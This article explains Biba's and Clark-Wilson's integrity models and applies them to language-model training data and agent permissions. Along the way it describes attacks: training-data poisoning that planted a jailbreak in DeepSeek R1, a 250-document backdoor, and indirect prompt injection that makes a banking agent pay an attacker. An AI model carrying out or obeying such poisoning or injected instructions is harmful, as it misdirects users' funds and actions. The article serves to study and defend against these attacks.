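# Applying the Biba and Clark-Wilson Integrity Models to AI Training Data and Agent Permissions

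## Two ways to corrupt an AI system and two models of integrity

In computer security, integrity is the protection of data and programs from improper change. Two formal models became standard. Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation wrote the first for the United States Air Force in 1977. David Clark and David Wilson published the second in 1987, with company accounts in mind. Neither model addresses machine learning, but researchers have lately returned to both because language models learn from text that strangers wrote, and because software built on language models now pays bills and edits code based on what it reads.

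Textbooks list integrity alongside confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who should not see it, and availability, which means keeping a system running. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. Stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, breaches confidentiality, while planting a hidden behaviour in the model breaches integrity. A defence against one may do nothing against the other, because a thief can copy the weights without changing them and a saboteur can doctor a public web page without learning any secrets.

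### Training, agents and an attack on each

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Its developers shape its behaviour through training rather than by writing rules. In the first stage, pretraining, they run the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web and public code repositories, and adjust its weights slightly after each batch of predictions to improve those predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text but makes a poor assistant. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights further using a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, such as example answers to typical questions or people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

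On its own, such a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are software functions such as a web search, a mailbox or a payment system. The model writes a request for a tool, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier follow the AI company Anthropic in defining agents as "models using tools in a loop". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made substantial progress on agents that complete long, multi-step tasks with less human oversight.

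Data poisoning attacks the training. The attacker plants material in the training data in order to change what the finished model does. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by the name Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it. As Banerjee and Aarne tell the story, the planted text later let users get past the model's safety rules. An outsider can do this without breaking into anything, though also without knowing whether the text will survive the developer's filters. Poisoning the fine-tuning data usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first. (Not always: where a developer trains on users' thumbs-up ratings, outsiders can vote.)

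Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which only 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears) in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. They infer that a similar number might be enough for a model of any size. That goes beyond the experiment, since the largest models have far more than 13 billion weights. Within the tested range, the finding still weakens the case for relying on a large collection to dilute a few bad pages.

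Indirect prompt injection attacks an agent while it is running, without altering its training. Suppose a customer asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and the bill contains an instruction to make an additional payment to another account. The model receives both the customer's request and the injected instruction as parts of the same text, and it may act on both. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) takes this case from AgentDojo, a public collection of test tasks for agents. A list of approved payees blocks the additional payment if the attacker's account is not on it, but it does not block an injected instruction to pay an approved biller twice.

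The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 and attributed it to a design that mixes trusted instructions with untrusted input and has no separate channel for commands. An attacker can also combine poisoning with injection. Raghavan and Schneier imagine someone who leaves coded instructions on web pages, waits for a developer to collect them for training, and then triggers the trained behaviour through input to an agent built on the model. Poisoning persists in the model's weights and affects everyone who uses them, whereas an injected instruction affects one run of one agent unless the agent stores it.

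### Biba and the fear of sabotage

Biba was working on Multics, a large time-sharing system on which many users ran programs on one computer. The Air Force wanted a version that could handle classified information, and the formal rules at the time covered who could see secrets. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the report in which Biba set out his model, extends those rules to cover who may change what.

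Biba's leading example is a database of interstate transport routes. Its contents are not secret, and many unimportant programs consult it, but military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency. Everyone should be able to read the database but almost nobody should be able to alter it, and no single secrecy level can express both requirements. Biba concluded that integrity needed a separate scale.

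Biba called an improper modification sabotage and distinguished two forms. In direct sabotage, the attacker overwrites the protected data. In indirect sabotage, the attacker corrupts something that the victim will later use of its own accord, such as a shared library routine. Biba compared the first to an attack with a knife and the second to "poison covertly placed in food". Data poisoning and indirect prompt injection are both indirect sabotage. The attacker doesn't need to break into the developer's computers or the bank's, because the developer collects the page and the agent opens the bill. Biba observed that stopping this kind of sabotage requires knowing, at each access, where the information originally came from and what path it took. Few collections of web text could provide this provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it.

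Biba defined integrity more narrowly than the everyday word. A subsystem has it if "it can be trusted to adhere to a well-defined code of behavior", whether or not that code is a good one. Someone outside the system must first establish that a program behaves properly, and Biba's model is meant to keep it that way. By this standard, a language model trained on foolish material has its integrity intact if its developers trained it exactly as they intended. A harder problem is that Biba expected program verification, the mathematical checking of code against a specification, to supply the initial assurance. No one can write a complete specification of what a large language model should do, let alone prove that its weights meet it. Biba's rules can therefore protect such a model from later corruption, but they give no reason to trust it initially.

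The MITRE report defines a subject as an active program or process, and an object as the passive data that a subject reads or changes. Running a program counts as reading it, because the subject gets its instructions from the object that holds them. This was a technical convenience in 1977, but it fits language models uncomfortably well because any text they read may serve as an instruction.

Biba's model gives every subject and object an integrity level, which ranks how far others can trust it not to corrupt them. Biba graded objects by how much sabotaging them could damage national security, and added compartments for separate areas of work such as logistics or budgets. He thought existing clearances would mostly work for grading people, because someone trusted not to leak information is unlikely to sabotage it. People who write web pages hold no clearances, so anyone training a model cannot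 grade them this way. Biba's rules restrict reading from lower levels and writing to higher ones, and some versions are stricter than others.

A reference monitor enforces Biba's rules. It is a small program that stands between subjects and objects and decides whether to allow each access. It must catch every access, resist tampering and provably apply the intended policy. Biba took the idea from an earlier study of military computer security, and it does not depend on his particular rules. He wrote that his rules were a defence against malice and had little effect on accidental damage.

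### Clark and Wilson and the fear of fraud

Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, were concerned with both accidental errors and fraud. They argued that the military concern with secrecy had little to offer businesses, whose main worry was incorrect records. A record can be wrong because somebody mistypes an amount, or because an authorized employee orders goods from a friend's company, confirms a delivery that never took place and approves the payment. Ranking people by trustworthiness does little to prevent this kind of fraud, because the employee already holds the necessary rank.

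Clark and Wilson took their remedy from bookkeeping. In double-entry accounts, a clerk who records a payment must also record what it was for, and the two entries must balance. They argued that a computer system should likewise let people change important data only through programs that someone has certified to keep the books consistent. It should also enforce separation of duty, splitting a task among independent parties so that none can complete a fraud alone. Their model sets out these requirements in nine rules. In October of the same year, ten years after Biba, a workshop met at Bentley College in Massachusetts in response to the paper. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the aim was to define a model for information integrity, so specialists still considered the question open.

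Because the two models have different purposes, they address different risks to AI systems. Biba's model deals with untrustworthy sources, such as anonymous pages collected by a web scraper. Clark and Wilson's deals with changes that bypass proper procedure or that one person can push through alone, such as examples that a member of staff slips into the fine-tuning set.

### Schneier's case for integrity

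Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, is the best-known advocate of the view that integrity is the main security problem of AI. In March 2025, he and Davi Ottenheimer wrote in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, that integrity would be paramount in a world of AI agents. *The Age of Integrity* (2025), published on the same blog in June, classes both prompt injection and the manipulation of training data as integrity violations, and tells anyone building an AI system that "integrity is your biggest security problem". In a January 2026 lecture, *Integrity in a World of AI*, Schneier (2026) described integrity as the most elusive of the three classic security properties and now the most important.

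These essays mention neither the Biba model nor the Clark-Wilson model. *The Age of Integrity* calls for research into the design of "integrous" systems. Two months later, Schneier and Ottenheimer wrote in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist, including digital signatures and formal verification. Schneier came closest to the older work in a conference talk in March 2026. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that he cited double-entry bookkeeping as a familiar process with integrity. Clark and Wilson had built a formal model on the same example almost forty years earlier. In the same talk, Schneier asked for authenticated sources, minimal privileges and a hard separation of content from command.

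This may be partly because Schneier uses the word "integrity" more broadly. His examples include the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another expected newton-seconds. Biba's rules would have accepted that number, since it came from a trusted contractor acting without malice. A certified check of the kind Clark and Wilson describe might have caught the error. Schneier also includes what he calls contextual integrity, which means using information only in ways that fit the setting in which someone gave it. This is closer to privacy than to anything in either model.

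His essay with Raghavan raises the more serious challenge. They write that prompt injection may be unsolvable in present language models because nothing inside the model marks one piece of text as more privileged than another. If so, a developer cannot expect the model itself to respect integrity levels, even when the text is clearly labeled with them.

### One set of rules for two questions

The developer has to decide which data may influence a model's training, and whoever deploys an agent has to decide which inputs may trigger its actions. In Biba's terms, a training run is a subject that reads documents and writes weights, and an agent is a subject that reads messages and uses its tools to write to a bank account or a code repository. The danger in both cases is that low-integrity information will alter something other people rely on.

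Researchers have begun to apply Biba and Clark-Wilson to AI, so far mainly to agents. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Biba directly. Once a language model has read untrusted data, its effective integrity drops and it may no longer authorise a high-integrity action. Because the language model cannot enforce this rule itself, a deterministic mechanism around it does so, in effect a reference monitor between the model and its tools. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) cites both Biba and Clark-Wilson as conceptual sources. Its restriction on what stored text of doubtful origin may authorise comes from Biba. It also requires at least two independent parties to agree before such text gains authority, which is Clark and Wilson's separation of duty.

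Biba's approach is too strict to apply literally to AI. It would rank the weights of a model trained on the open web as low as the least trustworthy text in the training data, and bar the model from any important work. An agent that opened one email from a stranger could no longer make payments. Yet, as Raghavan and Schneier point out, agents have to look at untrusted sources to be useful. Clark and Wilson faced a milder version of this problem, because every sales order starts as something a person typed. Their model lets a certified program check such input and either turn it into trusted data or reject it. However, it is much harder to certify a program to judge a paragraph of English than to check a sales order.

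## Choosing among Biba's rules

Biba's 1977 report contains several sets of rules, which differ mainly in what happens when a trusted program tries to read something untrustworthy. The reference monitor can refuse the read, or it can allow the read and then demote the program, leave the program to handle the data safely, or only record the event. Millen (2011), in *Biba Model*, notes that strict integrity, which refuses the read, is the version that became well known as the Biba policy. Recent work on AI agents tends to use demotion. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) adopts it under the name "low watermark", and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* combines it with Biba's strict reading rule. Two people who propose applying Biba to an AI system may therefore mean quite different systems.

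### Reading, writing and invoking

In all the policies, il(x) is the integrity level of a subject or object x, and il(x) ≤ il(y) means that x is trusted no more than y. If levels are simple ranks such as 1, 2 and 3, any two are comparable. But a level can also combine a rank with a set of compartments. It is then at or below another level only if its rank is no higher and the other level includes all of its compartments. In *Modeling Integrity*, Young gives the example of a program with compartments A and B and a file of the same rank with compartments B and C. Neither level is at or below the other, so under strict integrity the program may neither read the file nor write to it.

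Biba distinguished three kinds of access. A subject observes an object when the object's contents can affect the subject's later state. It modifies an object when it changes the contents in a way that a later observer could detect. It invokes another subject when it asks that subject for a service. Because the request changes the receiving subject's state, Biba treated invocation as a special case of modification and restricted it in the same direction: s1 may invoke s2 only if il(s2) ≤ il(s1).

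Execution is missing from this list because Biba counted it as observation. The distinction between executing and invoking has practical consequences. A level 1 program may load a level 3 library routine and run it, since that is only reading upwards, and the routine then acts with level 1 rights. The same program may not send a request to a level 3 service, which would act on the request with level 3 rights. (Some lecture notes call the invocation rule a rule about "executing" subjects, which blurs the difference.)

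*Security Models* (Stankovski Wagner, 2020) explains that without the invocation rule, "dirty" subjects could use clean tools to alter clean objects. The lecture adds that a designer may sometimes want to allow this, which it calls controlled invocation. For instance, a bank's customers need some way to ask the bank's software to make a payment, even though the bank trusts its own software more than theirs.

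Biba's rule allows ordinary subroutine calls only between subjects at the same level. Such a call takes two invocations, one to make the request and one to return control, so each subject needs the right to invoke the other. Biba also generally required that the invoking subject not learn directly whether its request had succeeded, presumably because the answer would be a message from a lower level to a higher one.

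### Refusing the read or demoting the reader

To compare the policies, suppose a level 3 program maintains Biba's database of transport routes, which is also at level 3. A level 1 file holds road reports that anyone may edit. The program tries to read the reports and then update the database.

Strict integrity has two rules for reading and writing, and levels never change:

- s may observe o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
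- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

The reference monitor blocks the program from opening the road reports, so the program stays at level 3 and can keep updating the database from better sources. Biba saw this easy recovery as an advantage, though the rule makes many objects unreadable to high-level programs. A program can both read and modify an object only if the two have the same level.

When Biba applied these rules to Multics, they covered input channels and directories as well as ordinary files. A process may accept input only over a channel whose level is at least its own, so a level 3 process can't accept input from a level 1 terminal. A program finds a file by following a path through directories, and an attacker who changes a name along the path can redirect the program to a different file. Biba therefore required that no object have a higher level than the directory containing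 it.

The low-water mark keeps the rules on modification and invocation but lets a subject observe anything. After each observation, the subject's new level is

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).

In the example, the program reads the road reports, falls to level 1, and then can't write to the database. If it had updated the database first and read the reports afterwards, the monitor would have allowed both, so a programmer has to think about the order of every read and write.

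Where levels include compartments, "min" means the greatest lower bound, which is the highest level at or below both levels. A subject can therefore lose access without reading anything of lower rank. In one of Stankovski Wagner's examples, Alice has the rank "private" and compartment A, and reads a file with the same rank and compartment B. Alice keeps the rank but loses the compartment, because the two levels have no compartment in common.

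Biba adapted the low-water mark from an older rule for secrecy, under which a program's level rose to match the most secret thing it had read. He conceded that in practice the integrity version "has rather disagreeable behavior". Even without an attacker, a subject can lose the ability to modify files it needs to change by reading lower-integrity data. Each read can shrink the set of files it may modify, which makes general-purpose programming awkward, and the only way to recover is to restart the subject.

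In *Biba's Other Policies*, Young calls this unnecessary lowering "label creep." UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026), a set of lecture slides, predicts that soon no subject will be able to access objects at high levels. That prediction fits a system whose programs run for months, but it is too pessimistic for one that starts a new program for each task, since each program begins at its full level.

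Strict integrity and the low-water mark both guard against indirect sabotage. Biba defined an information transfer path as a chain in which one subject reads object o1 and writes o2, another reads o2 and writes o3, and so on. A theorem guarantees that, under either rule, the last object in such a path never has a higher integrity level than the first.

The proof needs only one link of the chain, in which s reads o1 and then writes o2. Under strict integrity, the read requires il(s) ≤ il(o1) and the write requires il(o2) ≤ il(s), so

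il(o2) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o1).

Under the low-water mark, the read leaves the level of s at or below il(o1), and that level cannot rise before the write. The write still requires il(o2) to be no higher than the level of s, so again il(o2) ≤ il(o1). The same argument applies to each link, so the result holds for a chain of any length. Biba's proof for the low-water mark assumes that accesses happen one at a time and that each subject reads before it writes.

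The theorem holds whatever the programs do between reading and writing, and however many programs the information passes through. A designer can therefore apply it to programs too complicated to analyse, such as language models. It assumes that the levels were assigned correctly and that every access goes through the monitor.

### Leaving validation to the program

The ring policy keeps the rules on modification and invocation, fixes every level, and does not restrict observation. Biba named it after the protection rings in the Multics hardware. In the example, the program reads the road reports, stays at level 3 and updates the database. If someone has invented a bridge closure in the reports, the program may copy it into the database.

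This is a transfer path from level 1 to level 3, so the information flow theorem does not hold for the ring policy, although the UC Davis slides state that it does. Biba did not claim that it holds. He wrote that the policy gives no explicit protection against indirect threats, and that the program must use its own checks to validate what it reads.

Because Biba counted execution as observation, the ring policy also lets a level 3 program run level 1 code with level 3 rights. He mentioned the danger of Trojan horses (programs with a hidden malicious function) and left protection against them to programming conventions or explicit checks, such as confirming that a library routine is the correct one. A language model may treat any text it reads as an instruction, so letting it read freely is close to letting it run anyone's code.

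The report gives a worked example of validation in the Multics security kernel, the small core of the operating system that enforces the rules. The kernel has to accept arguments from untrusted programs. Biba proposed that it copy each argument into its own protected memory on entry and check the copy once, so that the calling program could not change the value after the check. The kernel must check that the caller was entitled to access the data it passed and that the kernel's specification allows the value. Both checks are feasible because the specification lists the acceptable values. There is no such list for the road reports, and if a checker already had a reliable record of bridge closures, the reports would be mostly unnecessary.

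### Recording the damage

Biba also considered letting labels fall on both sides. Under this variant, a subject takes on the lower of the two levels whenever it reads, and an object takes on the lower of the two levels whenever a subject modifies it:

il′(o) = min(il(s), il(o)).

The program in the example reads the road reports and drops to level 1. It is still allowed to update the database, which then drops to level 1 too. Every program that later reads the database also drops. Biba expected careless behaviour to reduce every subject and object to the lowest level of anything in use, and thought the variant ill-suited to a computer system. The variant makes improper modifications apparent but does not prevent them.

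Relabelling also changes what a level means. Purdue University's *Integrity*, another set of lecture slides, separates the quality of an object's information, which can change, from the importance of the object, which does not. The route database is just as important to military logistics after a bad update as before it. Lowering its label to 1 correctly warns readers about the contents, but it also removes the reason for the monitor to block further writes by level 1 programs.

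The audit variant avoids this by adding a second number. Each subject and object has a "current corruption level", cl, alongside its integrity level:

- When s observes o, cl′(s) = min(cl(s), cl(o)).
- When s modifies o, cl′(o) = min(cl(s), cl(o)).

Corruption levels do not restrict access. If they start out equal to the integrity levels in the example, both accesses succeed, and the database ends with an integrity level of 3 and a corruption level of 1. An administrator can then see that level 1 information might have entered the database, but not whether any did, because the program may have read the reports and ignored them. Biba noted that a detailed analysis of the program's computations could refine the corruption level.

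This is a crude form of provenance that records only the lowest level in an object's history. Biba thought it could help administrators in a benign environment but could not prevent harm, because the notice arrives only after the event. That objection matters less when an administrator can still act on the notice, for example by restoring an earlier copy of the database, than when the program has already sent money abroad.

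### Trusting the program itself

None of these policies deals with a program that is itself malicious or, as Biba thought more likely, incorrect. He called these internal threats and left them to program verification, because access checks at run time generally cannot catch them. A faulty level 3 program might read only level 3 files and write nonsense to a level 3 database, and every access would be legitimate. The Purdue University slides trace the problem to a difference between secrecy and integrity. A program must read a secret before it can leak it, but it can introduce bad information without reading anything. If a language model invents an account number, for example, no version of Biba's rules would stop it from writing the number to a file at its own level.

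Some trust in the program is therefore unavoidable, and the policies differ in how much they require. The same slides distinguish three meanings of trusting a program at level 3. The ring policy needs the program to produce level 3 output from any input. Strict integrity needs this only when the program reads nothing below level 3. The low-water mark policy needs the output to be as good as the program's worst input, whether that input is at level 3 or below. For language models, prompt injection is direct evidence against the ring policy's assumption. The other two assumptions are easier to believe, but models also violate them when they invent facts.

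Biba recommended strict integrity because it offered the greatest practicable protection and because a simple rule that applies everywhere is the easiest to understand and to enforce verifiably. The low-water mark gives similar protection, but he considered its shifting levels undesirable in practice. He expected strict integrity to be most useful where many subsystems need different degrees of protection and share data across levels. If all the data they share sits at the top level by convention, the reading rule restricts little.

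He also expected some users to find strict integrity too cumbersome, and suggested the ring policy for them. If even that proved too restrictive, a system could let subjects modify only objects at their own secrecy level, which gives some protection against direct sabotage. The audit variant was the last resort. Each step trades some protection for convenience, and the theorem no longer holds once a system moves from strict integrity to the ring policy.

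Ordinary permissions cannot replace the theorem. Biba examined access control lists, which name the users who may read or modify each object, and found that they do not support precise statements about indirect modification. Users can change the lists while the system runs. In Multics, anyone who could modify a directory could grant access to everything beneath it. A list can establish that only the route program may write to the database, but it does not show what the route program has been reading.

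A designer can use different policies for different parts of a system. One Linux design from Purdue University applies the low-water mark to most processes and the ring policy to a few trusted ones, such as the remote login service. The table below compares the policies for simple ranks without compartments.

| Policy | Forbids | Permits | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Reading lower levels; modifying or invoking higher ones | Reading the same level or higher; modifying or invoking the same level or lower | The program's output is sound if it reads nothing below its level |
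| Low-water mark | Modifying or invoking anything above the program's current level | Reading anything, at the cost of falling to the lowest level read | The program's output is as sound as its worst input |
| Ring policy | Modifying or invoking anything above the program's fixed level | Reading and executing anything without losing rights | The program validates everything it reads |
| Relabelling of objects | No reads or modifications | Any read or modification, after which labels may fall | Users check an object's current label before relying on it |
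| Audit variant | Nothing | Any access, with a record of possible corruption | The environment is benign and somebody acts on the record |

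## What Clark and Wilson's nine rules require

Biba's rules determine which programs may write to a file, but not what they may write. Clark and Wilson restricted the changes that programs may make. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), which NIST reprinted with the report of the Bentley College workshop, sets out nine rules for the programs that may make changes and the people who may run them.

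### Balanced books and divided duties

Clark and Wilson called a proper change a well-formed transaction and took the pattern from double-entry bookkeeping. When a firm pays a supplier $500, its cash and its debt to the supplier both fall by $500. If a bookkeeper records only one of these changes, the books no longer balance, and anyone who adds up the columns will notice. A program that makes the payment must therefore write both entries or neither.

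Clark and Wilson divided a purchase into four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. An employee who can do all four can record a false delivery and pay for it, which is the fraud that worried Clark and Wilson. The books would still balance, and only the missing stock would reveal the fraud. If a different person performs each step, the records should match the warehouse unless some of those people conspire.

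Workshop participants considered two people typing in the same figures a weak form of separation of duty, and preferred two people who reach the result by different methods. Clark and Wilson added that the people should have conflicting motives. A person has to judge whether they do, because a computer cannot deduce it.

### The rules in a small payment system

The model sorts data into constrained and unconstrained data items. Only certified procedures may change a constrained data item, such as a firm's ledger. An unconstrained data item comes from outside the integrity controls, such as a supplier's emailed invoice or anything a clerk types.

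The Clark-Wilson model also has two kinds of program. A transformation procedure is a certified program that takes constrained data from one valid state to another. An integrity verification procedure checks that all constrained data is in a valid state when the procedure runs. Each firm defines "valid" for itself. For example, a small firm might define its records as valid if debits equal credits, the cash account agrees with the bank statement, and every payment matches an order, a delivery and an invoice.

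People satisfy the certification rules, C1 to C5, by examining programs and lists. The computer applies the enforcement rules, E1 to E4, while the system runs. Four employees at this firm share the purchasing work, and a security officer named Erin certifies the software.

Rule C1 requires the verification procedure to check correctly that all constrained data is valid when the procedure runs. Erin has to confirm that the firm's checker compares payments with deliveries and does not just add up columns.

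Rule C2 requires each transformation procedure to keep valid data valid. A certifier approves each procedure for particular data, because a payment program that handles the ledger correctly may mishandle the payroll. Under rule E1, the computer stores the list of approved pairings of procedures and data, and blocks any other change to constrained data, including edits an administrator tries to make in a text editor.

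Rule E2 brings in the users. The computer keeps a list of access triples, each consisting of a user, a procedure and the data items that the procedure may touch on that user's behalf:

- (Ana, place order, {orders})
- (Ben, record delivery, {orders, deliveries})
- (Carol, enter invoice, {orders, invoices})
- (Dan, pay invoice, {orders, deliveries, invoices, ledger})

Dan cannot change the ledger with any other program, and he cannot record a delivery at all. When he runs "pay invoice", the procedure looks for a matching order, delivery and unpaid invoice. If it finds all three, it writes both ledger entries and marks the invoice as paid. Marking it as paid prevents a second payment of the same invoice, which a list of approved payees would allow.

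Rule C3 requires someone to certify that the triples separate duties properly. If Dan also held Ben's triple, the computer would still enforce the list under E2, but the list would fail C3. Rule E3 requires the computer to authenticate every user who runs a procedure, since the triples give no protection if Dan can log in as Ben. In comments written after the workshop, Clark and Wilson conceded that a computer cannot determine whether two accounts belong to one person. They proposed requiring two people to register a user. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* has the same problem with its two independent parties, and counts them as independent only if they use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains.

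Rule C4 requires every procedure to write enough information to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. The log is itself a constrained data item, so strictly speaking each of the four triples should include it. Rule C5 covers input from outside and causes the most trouble for AI. Rule E4 lets only the person who certifies a procedure change the lists attached to it, and forbids that person to run the procedure. For example, Erin can approve a new version of "pay invoice" but cannot run it.

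The workshop's working group on auditing wanted to delete rules E1, E4 and C3 as special cases of E2. Another group pointed out that the required separation of duty can depend on the data. For example, a firm may want one signature on a check below $1,000 and two on a larger one, which the four triples above cannot express.

### From a valid start to a valid state

The rules support an argument by induction. Let V be the set of valid states, and let s₀ be the state of the data when the verification procedure first runs. The argument has three premises:

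- s₀ ∈ V, by C1.
- If s ∈ V, then t(s) ∈ V for every certified procedure t, by C2.
- Each later state sₖ₊₁ equals t(sₖ) for some certified t, by E1.

So s₁ is valid, therefore s₂ is valid, and so on for any number of transactions. The third premise is that nothing else can change the data. A single edit in a text editor can take the ledger out of V, and C2 then guarantees nothing about the procedures that run afterwards.

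Unlike Biba's information flow theorem, which holds whatever the programs do between reading and writing, Clark and Wilson's argument depends entirely on what the programs do. But it covers the danger of a trusted program writing nonsense to a file at its own level, which Biba left to program verification.

The workshop's group on assurance doubted that the induction was sound for anything but "toy systems". The group wrote that if "valid" means only that the books balance, users could corrupt the accounts in any way that kept them balanced. It also doubted that a system is correct as a whole whenever each step is correct on its own. For example, suppose two procedures pay from separate accounts, and each is certified to keep its own account above zero. If the bank limits the firm's total payments per day, the two procedures can together break that limit while each works as certified. The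 induction is sound if V covers all the data and Erin certifies every procedure against the whole of V, but each certification then grows with the system.

In later comments, Clark and Wilson gave the verification procedure more importance. They wanted the check to recur, just as firms balance their books every year despite good controls all year round. If its only purpose were to establish a valid starting state, they noted, a firm could instead begin with an empty system, which has no data to corrupt. One commenter had objected that the check is necessary only because its designers do not trust the rest of their method, and Clark and Wilson agreed. A serious check must also compare the records with the outside world, for example by counting stock. Clark and Wilson saw that this requirement limits the model, since nobody can check a weather or election forecast against reality until the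 event.

### For any possible value

C5 applies to every transformation procedure that takes unconstrained input. Someone must certify that "for any possible value" of that input the procedure makes a valid change or none at all, either turning the input into constrained data or rejecting it. C2 doesn't already cover this, although the assurance group thought it did. C2 lets the certifier assume that the existing data is valid, but the input could come from an attacker, so under C5 the certifier may assume nothing about it.

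Carol's "enter invoice" procedure can meet C5 if invoices arrive as forms with fixed fields. The procedure checks that the supplier exists, that the order is open and that the amount equals the amount ordered, and it rejects everything else. The program sorts all possible inputs into a few cases, so Erin can reason about each case instead of trying every invoice.

Engineers can now do better than inspection for the first part of such a check, reading the fields. Microsoft's *EverParse*, which the company described in 2021, generates parsers, programs that test whether a string of bytes fits a format and extract its parts. Each parser comes with a machine-checked proof that it accepts exactly the messages that fit the format. Microsoft used it for more than a hundred kinds of message in the Windows component that passes network traffic to virtual machines. According to slides published by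 the IETF, the internet's standards body, the tool generated 30,000 lines of C code from a 6,000-line specification and checked the proofs in 82 seconds. The code also reads each byte at most once, so an attacker cannot change a value between the check and its use. Biba had the Multics kernel copy its arguments for the same reason.

A parser cannot detect that a well-formed message is false. A fraudster who knows an open order number can send a correctly formatted invoice for that order, and Carol's procedure will accept the invoice. C5 protects the state of the records, but the firm relies on Ben to catch the false invoice, because he records a delivery only when goods arrive.

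Now suppose that suppliers send ordinary letters, and a language model reads them and writes the entries. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, why the usual defence against malicious input does not work here. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed value to the database separately, so that no value can become a command. C5 requires this kind of guarantee. A language model does not separate commands from data, as Raghavan and Schneier also observed, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers prevent SQL injection.

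Erin would have a second problem even if every supplier were honest. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token letters, too many to test individually. A parser can receive a similarly vast number of inputs, but its code divides them into cases that a proof can cover. Nobody has shown how to find such a division in the weights of a large language model.

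Verification research has produced weaker guarantees. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate bounds on the probability P that a model's answer to one given prompt will pass a test. Their program builds a tree of possible answers, exploring the most probable first, and applies the test to each complete answer. If the passing answers found so far have total probability a, and the failing ones b, then

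a ≤ P ≤ 1 − b.

The bounds are certain at every stage of the search and tighten as it continues. C5 would require P = 1 for every possible prompt, but this method handles one prompt at a time. For many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues take a sample and estimate statistically. They tested five open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion weights for leaking private information, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. For every model and task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts they sampled from were risky, meaning that the probability of a bad answer exceeded a set threshold. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), other guarantees for models of this size also concern the software around the model, distributions of prompts, tests or records of actions, and none covers the worst-case behaviour of the model itself.

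As far as anyone can show, then, a language model cannot serve as a transformation procedure for outside input, but it can prepare input for one. If the model only fills in the invoice form, its output is unconstrained data, like anything a clerk types, and Carol's certified procedure can check it. A developer who uses a model to sort web pages for training can divide the work the same way, provided the procedure has something definite to check.

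### The quarrel with Biba

Clark and Wilson compared constrained and unconstrained data to two of Biba's integrity levels. In their reading, Biba's model lets data rise from the lower level to the higher only through a security officer or a trusted process outside the model. They called this unrealistic, because entering data is the most common thing a business system does. Rule C5 includes the upgrade in Clark and Wilson's own model and makes someone responsible for certifying it. Clark and Wilson also objected that Biba has no equivalent of E1. His rules let any level 3 program write to any level 3 file, including the ledger, whereas E1 lets only procedures certified for the ledger change it.

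The criticism is fair when applied to Biba's strict integrity policy, but less so when applied to his ring policy. The validation in his kernel example serves much the same purpose as C5, although no rule in his model requires anyone to certify it. A paper at the workshop showed how to enforce Clark and Wilson's rules with Biba's levels. One working group accepted that this was possible but did not find it "particularly useful or enlightening".

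### The price of certification

Clark and Wilson admitted that certification is complex and prone to error, and that someone must repeat it after each program change. They therefore moved as much as they could into the enforcement rules, which work the same way for every application. The assurance group called the enforcement mechanism "a solved problem" but had doubts about certification.

Later experience with mathematical proof, the most rigorous form of certification, supports the admission. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) describes seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof. After adding one feature, the developers needed about a person-year to verify the kernel again, so a firm that revises its payment software every month could not certify it this way.

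AI has begun to make formal proofs easier to write. Donaldson found that the leading language models of late 2025 had become markedly better at it, and he used one to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a proof-checking language he had never used before. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, because a conventional program checks every step. A language model can therefore help certify the "enter invoice" procedure, even though no one can certify a language model to replace that procedure. People must still specify what counts as a valid invoice, and Donaldson considers writing specifications harder than enthusiasts have claimed.

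### Too much machinery for a chat assistant?

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a security layer for OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant, and surveys seven access-control models for use in that layer. Metere dismisses Clark-Wilson as "overengineered for chat-mediated AI" and objects that it relies on each application to define its own verification procedures. He chose Bell-LaPadula, a secrecy model, as the main control.

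Metere's first selection criterion largely determines the result. Under it, the main risk is disclosure of regulated data, such as health records, rather than modification or fraud, so any integrity model would fail. The objection about verification procedures is stronger, because a conversation has no accounts to reconcile and its valid states are hard to define. Separation of duty also adds little in a single-user assistant, where the person who approves an action is usually the person who asked for it.

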